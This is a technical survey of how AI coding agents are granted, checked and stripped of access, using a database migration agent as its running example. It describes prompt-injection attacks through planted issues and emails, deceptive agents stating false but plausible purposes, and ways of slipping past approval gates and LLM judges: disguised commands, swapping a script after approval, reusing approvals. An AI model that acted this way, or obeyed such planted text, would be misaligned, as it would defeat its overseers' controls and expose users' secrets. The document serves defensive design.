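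If the X-ray was unclear, the same referral is part of a best plan for treatment, so the auditor finds no violation. But a doctor who wanted the fee could have made that referral too. Tschantz and colleagues call this tenable deniability. They regard proof of compliance as practically impossible because some other purpose can nearly always explain the same actions. An action can also be for a purpose it never achieves, as when a doctor refers a patient for treatment but the test fails, which happens one time in five.

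They also need to exclude actions that accompany a plan without contributing to it. An action is redundant if the same sequence without it would still reach the goal. Requiring each action to be necessary would be too strict. If two specialists could each read the X-ray, neither referral is necessary, but the one the doctor makes is not redundant, because the rest of his sequence would not produce a diagnosis. Discounting already rules out a pointless detour before the diagnosis, but not a pointless referral afterwards, which leaves the total unchanged. They therefore add an option to stop and do nothing, and reject any best plan if another equally good plan does less.

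The migration is a small case of the same kind. Suppose the log shows this sequence:

```
inspect table → run script 114 → read 200 customers → open pull request
```

Without the third step, the column would still exist and the pull request would still be accurate, so the query did not serve the migration. If the script had instead stopped because some postcodes contain letters and the new column accepts only numbers, the agent would have had to read the affected rows to correct it, and the same query would have served the migration. A list of permitted tables could not distinguish these cases, because the query is the same in both.

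This test has serious limits in practice. Somebody has to build the model, with its states and rewards, and an auditor applies it after the event. The test also assumes that people plan perfectly, so it flags someone who honestly but clumsily pursued the right purpose, and coding agents often take clumsy routes. It also has trouble when someone has two purposes at once. A traveller from Philadelphia would drive to a meeting in New York or a lecture in Washington if that were his only trip, but he flies to both because he has no time to drive to both, so neither purpose alone explains either flight.

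### Where the purpose comes from

A system can take the purpose of a request from the agent, the user, or a document written before the task began.

The agent's own statement is the most detailed and can cover a step that nobody foresaw, such as reading rows with bad postcodes. It is also the least reliable, because any text that misleads the agent about what to do can also shape the reason it gives.

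The user's request comes from someone with authority over the task, and a stranger cannot change it. But requests are short, and one like "Fix the problem in the issue and run the migration" hardly limits what the agent may do. It also refers the agent to an issue written by a stranger for the details. When the agent runs unattended at night, there is no new request at all.

In a task contract, a responsible person describes the task, its permitted steps and its outputs in advance. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) developed an early form of this. It defines a purpose as a workflow, a set of steps with rules about their order. When a request arrives, the framework checks whether the user may perform that step on that data for that purpose. It also checks whether the workflow can still finish, since access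 for a purpose that can no longer be achieved has no justification. In the paper's example, a job-finding company may read a student's exam results only after the student has agreed at an earlier step.

The second check can be slow because the system has to find people for all the remaining steps, and rules such as "a different employee must do this one" make the search hard. A nightly job with one agent and a handful of steps should avoid most of that delay. A contract suits the migration well for this reason and because the task hardly changes. Its weakness is that it has no steps for handling unexpected failures.

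### From a request to enforceable limits

Three recent designs derive limits from the user's request, without using the agent's declared purpose. In each, a language model may help interpret the request, but deterministic code checks the agent's actions.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system built at Google that writes a new policy for every task. The developer first decides which information an attacker cannot influence, such as the user's name, the date and the names of folders. A language model receives the request, this trusted information and the tool descriptions, but no emails or file contents. For each tool operation, the model writes whether the agent may use it, a pattern the arguments must match, and a human-readable reason. When the agent proposes a command, code compares it with the patterns. If the command fails this check, the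 agent gets the reason and can try something else.

The example policy for the request to answer urgent work emails allows sending mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject. It also forbids deleting mail. Fixed code enforces such a policy exactly as written, including its mistakes. The recipient pattern looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept an address at work.com.example.net.

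Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented office tasks with files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes, since every task required some change. They then planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed only slightly fewer tasks with Conseca than with no policy, but the security result comes from a single planted message, and nobody tried to defeat the policy.

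*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) puts a similar check in a gateway between the agent and the application. The gateway derives a short-lived "intent certificate" only from the authenticated user's message, not from attachments or tool results. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, such as read, update or export, the records they may involve, the largest permitted effect, and the level of confidence in the interpretation. The gateway then hides every tool that the certificate or the company's standing policy excludes. When the agent calls a visible tool, the gateway estimates the effect of the call and compares it with the certificate. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50 and the agent submits 2350, the gateway refuses or asks the user to clarify. If an action is risky but consistent with the certificate, the gateway can turn it into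 a draft for review. It does not execute actions immediately when confidence in the interpretation is low.

A faulty certificate cannot give the agent more than the standing policy allows, because every call has to pass both the certificate and the policy. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate has to represent the request correctly and the estimate of each effect must not be too low.

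Tests support this. In a toy comparison with seven hostile or ambiguous tasks, hiding tools still let two unsafe actions through, while checking each call let none through. In a larger test of 176 synthetic tasks, run without a language model, the standing policy alone failed in every hostile or mismatched case, either by showing the agent an unjustified high-risk tool or by accepting an action outside the request. This never happened with certificates. But the standing policy alone also carried out no unsafe actions, because it already turned risky changes into drafts. The share of harmless tasks that finished without review stayed at 43%, and when the researchers wrote the certificates, the gateway asked for clarification in another 14%.

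In 306 trials where real models interpreted the requests, again no unsafe action took effect. However, the gateway accepted drafts outside the user's request in 9% to 27% of the hostile or mismatched cases. A draft does no harm until somebody approves it, but a tired reviewer might approve one by mistake. Stricter certificates removed these drafts but also blocked a lot of useful work.

IntentCap, the design in Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, controls where each part of an action may come from. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named repository. Hidden text in a PDF names another repository. A rule that allows opening issues would not notice the change. IntentCap therefore assigns every field of an action to one of four sources:

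| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, chosen files, destinations, approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The available operations and the credential's scope |
| Results and files | Observed values, such as the contents of a table |

The software first labels each input by its source and extracts the user's choices. A language model then proposes a lease, which is a permission for one specific operation with a limited number of uses and an expiry time. Before the operation runs, a fixed checker confirms that every field comes from its proper source and that the lease doesn't exceed what the user authorized. In the example, the repository name has to match a name in the user's request, and the name in the PDF doesn't, so the checker refuses the lease.

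Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-relevant events from four public test collections, and the checker accepted none of the unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate set. When they merged the four sources into one trusted context, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This strongly supports keeping the sources apart, at least against attacks like those in these collections. But a replay cannot show how a live agent would respond to a refusal, and the researchers left attacks on the labelling itself to future work.

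In the migration, IntentCap would prevent the stranger's issue from determining where the agent posts. It would give less protection over what the agent posts, because the text of a pull request is a data field that may draw on anything the agent has read. The agent could therefore copy two hundred addresses into the pull request from a legitimate source.

### False but plausible purposes

The main objection to declared purposes is that a false one is easy to state. The stranger's issue could claim that the fault appears only with certain addresses. The agent believes this and, in good faith, requests the database password to "reproduce the fault in migration 114". The reason is specific, fits the task and matches the registered use of the password. If that is enough to obtain a secret, an attacker only has to supply the agent with such a reason. A deceptive agent, one that pursues a goal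 it conceals, could also write the same sentence.

The objection defeats any system that grants access because of what the agent writes. One response is to treat the statement as evidence, not authority, so that the system may refuse a request or pass it on for closer review because of its stated purpose, but no statement can widen the grant. Zhou and Zhang show why even a restricted answer needs this rule. Suppose a workflow asks some source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer has no room for hidden instructions, yet a "yes" from a source with no right to approve could send confidential data out of the company. PORTICO, covered in the section on revocation, also does not treat an agent's rationale as authority. The rule stops injected and overreaching agents from gaining more access through what they write, but it does not prevent errors or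 the misuse of access an agent already has.

The system can also compare the agent's stated purpose with the secret's registered use, and the next section describes a tool, svault, that does something similar. This comparison works best against an agent that oversteps without hiding it. For example, an agent may truthfully say it wants the payment key "to fill missing payment statuses", but the key is registered for testing the checkout page. The comparison also catches some errors, such as a request for the production password when the task concerns the test database. It is weak against prompt injection, because an attacker can guess that a database password is for migrations and word the issue to match.

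Limits derived from the user's request or from a task contract are much stronger against a deceived agent, because they apply whatever the agent believes or writes. If the contract for the migration includes running script 114 and opening a pull request with fixed fields, then reading addresses is outside the contract, however the agent describes it. The same limits stop the payment query, and they stop a careless agent from printing its environment if the policy covers that command. They fail when the user has told the agent to do whatever the untrusted text says. Conseca allowed the planted forwarding request when the user had asked the agent to do whatever urgent emails required, and "fix whatever the issue describes" would let the stranger's instructions through in the same way.

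Finally, the declared purpose is useful as a record. If an agent declared "add a column" and then read two hundred addresses, the log shows the mismatch without anyone having to guess the agent's motives. This can reveal error, injection or overreach, but only once the access has begun, so it can at best limit further damage. The statement must also be specific enough for the agent's actions to contradict it. "Database maintenance" is consistent with almost anything, so a useful entry gives the table, the operation and where the result will go.

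Comparing an agent's actions with its past behaviour, the defence against Mallory, should work better for the nightly job than for customer service, because the job does nearly the same thing every night. Its first read of customer addresses would stand out. But the agent could still have a plausible excuse, as the doctor did, if it spread the reads over many nights or made them on a night when the postcodes really did cause a failure.

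An agent's declared purpose therefore has a modest role. It helps with honest mistakes and open overreach, and it gives investigators something to check. Protection against an attacker must come mostly from limits that do not depend on the declaration.

### Choosing a plan within the grant

An agent that declares its purpose truthfully can still get more access than the task needs. For example, it can fill the payment-status column either by querying the payment service or by copying the existing field. Both serve the same purpose, so a check on purpose alone would allow both.

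The planning account can even favour the wrong action. Suppose the payment service has fresher data, so querying it earns a reward of 10 and copying the field earns 9. An auditor who follows Tschantz and colleagues would accept the query as being for the migration and flag the harmless copy, because someone who cared only about the migration would choose the plan with the higher reward.

Zhou and Zhang's rule that a plan's needs should fit the grant, A(π) ⊆ G, avoids this because it requires only a plan that is good enough. The plan π comes from Π_q(g), the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q. If the company accepts a quality of 8, both plans qualify, but only the copy fits a grant that excludes the payment service. When several plans fit, the system should also weigh how much access and disclosure each involves, how much it costs, and how often it would interrupt the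 user.

The order of these steps matters. MiniScope chooses permissions only after the agent has proposed a plan, so it cannot steer the agent away from the payment query. Prudentia, another system in the survey, gives the planner the policies and data-handling rules beforehand, so the planner can avoid the query. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should reflect this difference. A test that fixes the plan in advance measures only how closely the permissions match that plan, and misses a less intrusive plan that would have worked as well.

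Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. One plan may read sensitive records on the company's own machine, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside service. Which is worse depends on the company's policy, and Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting both plans with their drawbacks. Someone also has to set q. If the company requires the freshest payment data, the copy no longer qualifies and the agent has a legitimate reason to ask for more access.

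An agent's report that no plan fits its grant may be false. A planted instruction could make the agent overlook the existing field and ask for the payment key, giving a reason that is accurate for the plan it chose. Whoever decides on the request should therefore check for an adequate plan within the current grant before considering a wider grant.

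## Should a rule, a model or a person decide each request?

When the migration agent asks for the database password, or for more access than its grant allows, a rule, a model or a person must decide the request. A fixed rule is fast and gives the same answer every time. A judge, which is a language model separate from the agent, can assess a request that nobody wrote a rule for, but it makes mistakes. A person can investigate and ask colleagues, but costs the most and gets tired. Many designs therefore sort secrets and actions into tiers by sensitivity. Rules decide routine requests, a judge decides uncertain ones, and a person decides those that could do the most damage.

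### What a review is worth

A simple system needs only rules and a person to decide requests. On the scientific computing platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an agent may by default read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. The user must always confirm before the agent submits a workflow, even if they have turned off confirmation for ordinary commands.

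The reasoning behind tiers is a comparison between expected harm and the cost of review. Let p be the probability that a request is improper, H the damage it would do, and m the share of improper requests that the reviewer misses. Each review costs c. The reviewer also wrongly refuses a share f of the proper requests, and each wrong refusal costs D in delay. A review is worthwhile if

p(1 − m)H > c + (1 − p)fD

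The left side is the average harm that the review prevents. This example ignores wrong refusals and assumes that a judge costs one cent per request and misses 10% of improper ones, while a person costs $2 in working time. If one request in 1,000 to read a project file is improper and does $5 of damage, the expected harm is half a cent per request, so a rule should allow it. If one push to the repository in 100 is improper and does $100 of damage, the expected harm is $1, which justifies a judge but not a person. For the production password, one improper request in 100 might do $50,000 of damage, an expected harm of $500. The judge would leave about $50 of that, so a person is worth adding if they catch more than 4% of what the judge missed.

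The formula treats p and m as fixed, but both can change. An attacker who knows that edits inside the project go unreviewed will put harmful code there and wait for an approved command to run it, and people miss more as the number of prompts grows. H is the easiest of the three to change. If the company backs up the customers table before each migration, it can repair the damage from a bad script in an hour instead of losing the data, and the request may belong in a lower tier.

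### One request through svault

Svault's *Policy engine* describes a small open-source tool that runs agents' requests for secrets through a fixed series of checks. The documentation is unusually specific about the design but gives no evidence of how well it works.

The owner first gives each secret a scope, a tier and a description of what it is for. Svault encrypts this information so that an agent cannot read it and write a request to match. For the migration, the request might look like this:

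```
svault get DB_PASSWORD -v production --scope database \
  --reason "apply migration 114" --caller migration-agent
```

A background program that holds the key then makes these checks, and refuses the request if any of them fails:

1. The secret must not be sealed, which is a lock that follows repeated refusals.
2. The reason must have at least 10 characters and not be a placeholder.
3. The caller must hold the requested scope, and the scope must match the secret's.
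4. Any extra conditions must hold. The owner can name the permitted callers and set time windows, such as 01:55 to 02:30 for the nightly job.
5. The caller must be within its rate limit, for instance 20 requests an hour.
6. The secret's tier determines whether the judge also has to approve.

The agent supplies the caller's name itself, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection could give another agent's name. The log also records the operating system's user ID, which the agent cannot forge.

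The judge compares the stated reason with the descriptions of the secret and of the vault that contains it, and gives the request a score. The result depends on the tier and on whether the judge is working:

| Tier | Judge working | Judge unavailable | Judge switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Medium | Allow above a threshold | Allow and flag in the log | Allow and flag in the log |
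| High | Allow above a stricter threshold | Refuse | Only a person may read it |

The owner can also have the judge check requests for a particular low-tier secret. While the judge is working, even high-tier requests don't need a person's approval, so Svault relies on its judge more than the usual three-tier arrangement does.

A system that allows requests when a check is unavailable fails open, and one that refuses them fails closed. If the company gives the repository token a medium tier, which fails open, and the database password a high tier, which fails closed, an outage at the judge's provider stops the migration but not the pull request. That is reasonable if the rules alone would usually be enough for the repository token. But anyone who can cut the connection to the judge can remove the medium tier's extra protection, so somebody has to read the flagged entries.

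A refused agent sees only "denied: request not authorized for this secret". The log records the actual reason, including the judge's score, for the owner. After five refusals within five minutes for a medium-tier or high-tier secret, Svault seals that secret, and no agent can get it until a person removes the seal. The count covers all callers, so a caller can't avoid the seal by changing its name. An attacker who can make the agent send five bad requests can therefore stop the migration, but this is better than letting him keep trying until one succeeds.

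Once a request passes, Svault gives the agent the raw password, as Vault does, and the agent can leak it without any further check. Svault also doesn't protect against a hostile process running under the same user account, a problem covered in the section on sandboxes.

### How often judges are wrong

Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, of which 10 are improper. A judge that misses 10% of the improper ones lets one through and correctly refuses nine. If it also refuses 2% of the 990 proper requests, it makes about 20 wrong refusals. About 29 refusals then reach a person, and roughly two thirds of them are mistakes. Because improper requests are rare, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the judge refuses few of the proper requests.

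Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a model that approves commands in place of the user. Rules first allow reading and searching, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later. Everything else goes to the model, which works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it answers. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. With both stages, wrong blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

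Applying these rates to the same 1,000 requests shows the trade-off:

| Judge | Improper requests allowed | Proper requests refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative (10% missed, 2% wrongly refused) | 1.0 | 20 | 29 |
| Fast filter only | 0.7 | 84 | 93 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 4 | 12 |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the judge missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the branch's history.

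*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar judge in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The judge reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex normally works. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. On artificial test cases, the judge missed 9.7% of the actions that went too far and 0.7% of the prompt injections. OpenAI stresses that changing the reviewer gives Codex no new permissions, because the same actions still need approval.

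The two companies' rates are not comparable, because each company chose its own test cases and both have an interest in good results. Both also improve their judges. The safety firm Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's judge, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with the judge on. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models without the judge, so this test shows little about the judge.

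Models that choose an agent's permissions before a task make similar errors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one classifier removed a permission the task needed 21% of the time, and another did so 11% of the time. The paper recommends tuning the classifier to deny high-risk permissions and allow low-risk ones, which is the same logic as Svault's two thresholds.

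### What the judge reads

A judge can be persuaded into a wrong decision. Svault's judge is exposed to this because it scores a reason that the agent writes. Anthropic gives its judge only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and removes the agent's explanations and all tool outputs. If the stranger's issue leads the agent to try to post its environment variables, the judge receives only a command that would publish secrets and the user's request for a migration. The judge performed worse on the cases of excess when it also received the agent's text and the tool outputs. However, if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the restriction prevents the judge from checking where the agent got the name.

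The text of a command may also reveal little about its effects. "make migrate" runs whatever steps the project's Makefile lists under that name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a copy of the working environment with no network access. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

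In one test case, much like the running example, the user asked for a migration with "make migrate", but the command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed it, while Caper blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then read the script, backed up the database and ran only the migration, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request can lead to harm. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. That share was between 14.8% and 18.8% with five systems that judged the text of requests and commands, and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which they hid the harm inside a tool and paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Caper's judge blocked the command in 61.8% of the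 harmless tasks when it worked without the record of effects, and in 1.0% when it had the record.

This is good evidence that a judge needs to see effects, though none of the attackers in these tests adapted to Caper. The comparison also ran Claude Code with models from two other companies, one as the agent and one as the judge, so it does not measure Anthropic's product as sold. Caper can undo only local changes, so to use it for the nightly job, the company would need a copy of the production database to try the migration on.

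Caper, Claude Code and Codex all explain refusals to the agent, while Svault hides the reason. Hiding it makes sense when a judge scores a sentence, because an explanation helps an attacker write a better one. Explaining makes sense when the judge assesses what a command does, because the agent usually has to do something different to pass, as it did with the backup.

### How carefully people decide

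Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93%, then 97% in August 2026. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. In 25% of interactive sessions, users avoided the prompts altogether by starting with all permission checks off.

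The strongest evidence for approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many prompts, comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding a real database would probably do better, but they may well show the same decline over a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of developers who use coding agents, lists this decline as a hypothesis for future testing.

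People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts were few and in plain language, which probably explains much of the difference from the coding study. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since the action people approved most often was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome.

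In a second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions, but people approved 46% of them. At that rate, the person in the earlier calculation would approve about four of the nine improper requests that the judge had refused. With the one the judge approved, about five of the ten would get through. Yan's prompts used the same neutral wording for every group, so a prompt that includes the judge's objection might work better.

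A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This left most decisions for later, when they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Their block rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on everything. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected, but the experiment can't confirm this. For the company, "ask" is a weak rule for anything it already knows the agent should never do, so it should forbid reading the payment key outright.

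Anthropic made the judge the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the default because the experiment compares the judge with people who click through prompts, while the advice is about people who read carefully. A person is worth having in the top tier only if few enough requests reach it for them to read each one carefully.

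### What a prompt should show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

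Agent Secret, a small open-source broker for Mac computers, asks the user for approval with a prompt that shows the agent's reason, the exact command, the folder it will run in and the name of each secret it will receive. If the user agrees, the broker gives the secret values only to that command. The user can make an approval reusable, but it covers only the same command, folder, account and secrets, for a limited time and number of uses. The developers warn that the tool does not restrain a malicious command once the user has approved it.

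*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. The practitioners judged an action by how risky it was, how much it could affect and whether it fitted the task, but they often did not know what the agent was doing with their data. The researchers recommend making an action's consequences easier to review and showing whether the user can undo it. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because otherwise the agent may propose another version of it. They warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing rule, because the user may have given them out of tiredness.

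A useful prompt for the migration would therefore contain something like this:

```
Action:      run script 114 on the production database
Effect:      adds 1 column to customers; deletes nothing
Tested on:   last night's copy, 41,200 rows, no errors
Secret:      database password, for this command only
Undo:        restore tonight's backup, about 20 minutes
Requested:   migration task set up by the developer
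```

The effect should come from a trial run or a check of the script, not from the agent, which may have been misled.

### Separating the request from the approval

Separation of duties is a long-standing accounting rule that prevents one person from both requesting and approving a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to agents that can run commands and change files. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate with 17 fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, that counts as a refusal. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the log.

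Actions reach the gate either as ordinary commands or in a structured form that lists the type of operation, the full file paths and the other details separately. The structured form matters because many different commands can perform the same action. A rule that forbids deleting a certain file may miss the deletion if the command uses a shortened file name or deletes the file through a Python program.

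Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. These comprised 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get around the rules by disguising an action, 31 attacks on the approval process, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing rule file. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so the main results cover the other 117:

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
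|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox caused the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, since nothing else changed between those versions. It also caused all the refusals of normal tasks. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder where the sandbox blocked writes, so giving both the same permissions for that folder should prevent at least some of these refusals. The first count of wrongly refused tasks was 11 (20.4%), but five of them only read files, and the real sandbox would have allowed them.

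The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates agree partly by luck, because the model had predicted a different five. In one real failure, the agent deleted a file outside its folder because the file was on another drive.

The benchmark had no human approvers, and the main results count every request to a person as approved. This assumption is harsh, although the approval rates above suggest it is not absurd. It probably helps explain why the strongest version still let through 23% of the openly dangerous actions. It also inflates the failure rate in another of the study's comparisons, in which Jing told three language models to require approval before anything dangerous and asked them to decide on 150 of the cases. They permitted 78.1%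 of the dangerous actions, but that figure includes actions for which they asked for approval. The variation between runs is more informative. With settings meant to minimise randomness, each model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 49% to 71% of the cases.

The study is a preprint by one researcher, who tested the system on one Windows computer. Its results are stronger evidence for using fixed checks outside the agent than for any particular percentage.

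### One approval for one exact command

The first version of the gate approved the description of an action but did not check the file that would run. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and run it. When Jing tried seven variations of this swap, two deleted a decoy file. The corrected gate records a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and both the gate and the executor recompute it before the file runs. None of the seven variations worked against this version. In the full benchmark, the executor's check raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%.

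The other weakness was that an agent could reuse an approval. The system blocked 77.8% of such attempts, and 100% once each approval was valid for only one use. The executor itself now records that an approval has been used, so a fault elsewhere cannot make it valid again. An exact fingerprint would not have prevented reuse. If script 114 converts prices from dollars to cents, for example, running the same bytes a second time makes every price a hundred times too high.

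A fingerprint also covers only the files included in it. If script 114 loads a second file, an attacker can change that file, so the approval has to cover both. The database may also change between approval and execution, so a script that was safe for yesterday's table may fail on today's. This is a reason to repeat the trial run just before the job.

Single-use approvals also let the nightly migration run when nobody is awake to answer a prompt. Without one, a system that treats silence as refusal would stop the migration every time. The developer can read script 114 in the afternoon, check the trial run's result, and approve those exact bytes for one run between 01:55 and 02:30. If the agent then needs to read a second table, the judge can allow it if the read exposes little. A request to change that table waits until the developer is back at work.

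## How is access taken back?

Suppose the nightly job starts at 02:00, and at 02:04 the developer on call gets an alert that the migration agent has posted its environment variables in a public comment. The variables include the database password and a repository token that lasts 15 minutes. The developer can let credentials expire, revoke them, rotate secrets or stop the agent's process, each of which has a different effect.

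### Expiry, revocation, rotation and stopping

Expiry ends a credential at a time the issuer set in advance. Revocation ends a grant or a credential before that time. Rotation replaces a secret, so every copy of the old value stops working, including copies nobody knows about. Stopping the agent's process prevents it from taking its next step but does not revoke its credentials, so anyone who copied them can still use them.

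How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how each service checks a credential. The issuer created the repository token at 02:00, and the developer revokes it at 02:04:

| What the outsider copied | How the service checks it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Signature and expiry time only | 02:15 |
| Token | Online check, with the answer kept for 60 seconds | 02:05 at the latest |
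| Token | Online check for every request | Almost immediately |
| Database password | Comparison with the current password | When somebody rotates it |

In the first row, the service never checks with the issuer that the token is still valid, so the token works for another 15 − 4 = 11 minutes. In the second row, the service may have checked just before 02:04 and can reuse the result for up to a minute. Checking on every request removes this delay, but it slows each request, and the service has to refuse all requests when the issuer is unreachable. Revoking the token does not affect the password, which has no expiry date.

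After access is revoked, the number of operations an agent can still complete may matter more than how long it can keep making them. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for v(TTL + δ) operations, where v is the request rate, TTL is how long a service may rely on old information, and δ is how long notice of the revocation takes to arrive. With a 60-second TTL and a five-second delay, an agent that makes two requests a second could complete 130 requests after revocation.

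Changing a PostgreSQL password doesn't disconnect an agent that is already connected, because PostgreSQL checks the password only when a program opens a connection. The developer has to end the open sessions as well. Rotation also locks out every legitimate program that still has the old value, which is one reason old secrets survive for years.

Even stopping an agent may not stop the work it has started. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. LangGraph.js reported that it had aborted a run, but the tool's effect still happened afterwards. In LlamaIndex Workflows, the cancel command did not reach work in a separate thread, so that work also took effect later. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK handled one such case more safely by rejecting a timeout for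 a type of tool it could not interrupt.

### Ending access with the subtask

Companies usually revoke access after an incident or at the end of a job, but an agent can stop needing access partway through a job and still hold it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that removes temporary access when the subtask that justified it ends.

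In his example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and pass it on to another. The company first supplies a task contract, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
At the start:  read and write src/api.py and its test
On request:    read and write src/serialization.py,
               until tests pass, the subtask ends or the phase ends
Never:         read notes/packaging.md
               change requirements.txt
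               contact any network host
```

PORTICO compiles the contract into starting permissions, rules for granting more, rules for closing those grants, and prohibitions that override everything else. When the agent finds it has to change the serialization file, it sends a request, which can only select a rule already in the contract. PORTICO checks the file, the operation and the phase of the task against that rule.

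If they match, PORTICO issues a grant and creates handles for it. A handle is an opaque reference, such as g0001:r1, that only PORTICO can connect to a particular file and operation. The grant only adds the handle to the options the agent receives at its next step. To use the file, the agent then invokes a tool with that handle, and PORTICO confirms that the handle is live and covers the operation before letting the tool run.

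The grant closes when the tests pass. PORTICO then removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. It accepts the test result only from a test process it started itself. The software that manages the task or a logged-in person can also close a grant. If the agent writes "subtask complete", PORTICO records the message but leaves the grant open.

Santos-Grueiro defines the requirement exactly. A capability α is a pair (β, κ), in which β describes the operation and κ identifies the grant, its episode (the period for which the grant is open) and the handle. If V_t is the set of capabilities that the agent can use at turn t, and c is the first turn after closure, then

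α ∉ V_t for every t ≥ c

If the agent needs the same file again later, a new trusted event, such as a new phase or a person's approval, can lead to a new capability with the same β and a different κ. The old handle stays invalid even if the agent still has it.

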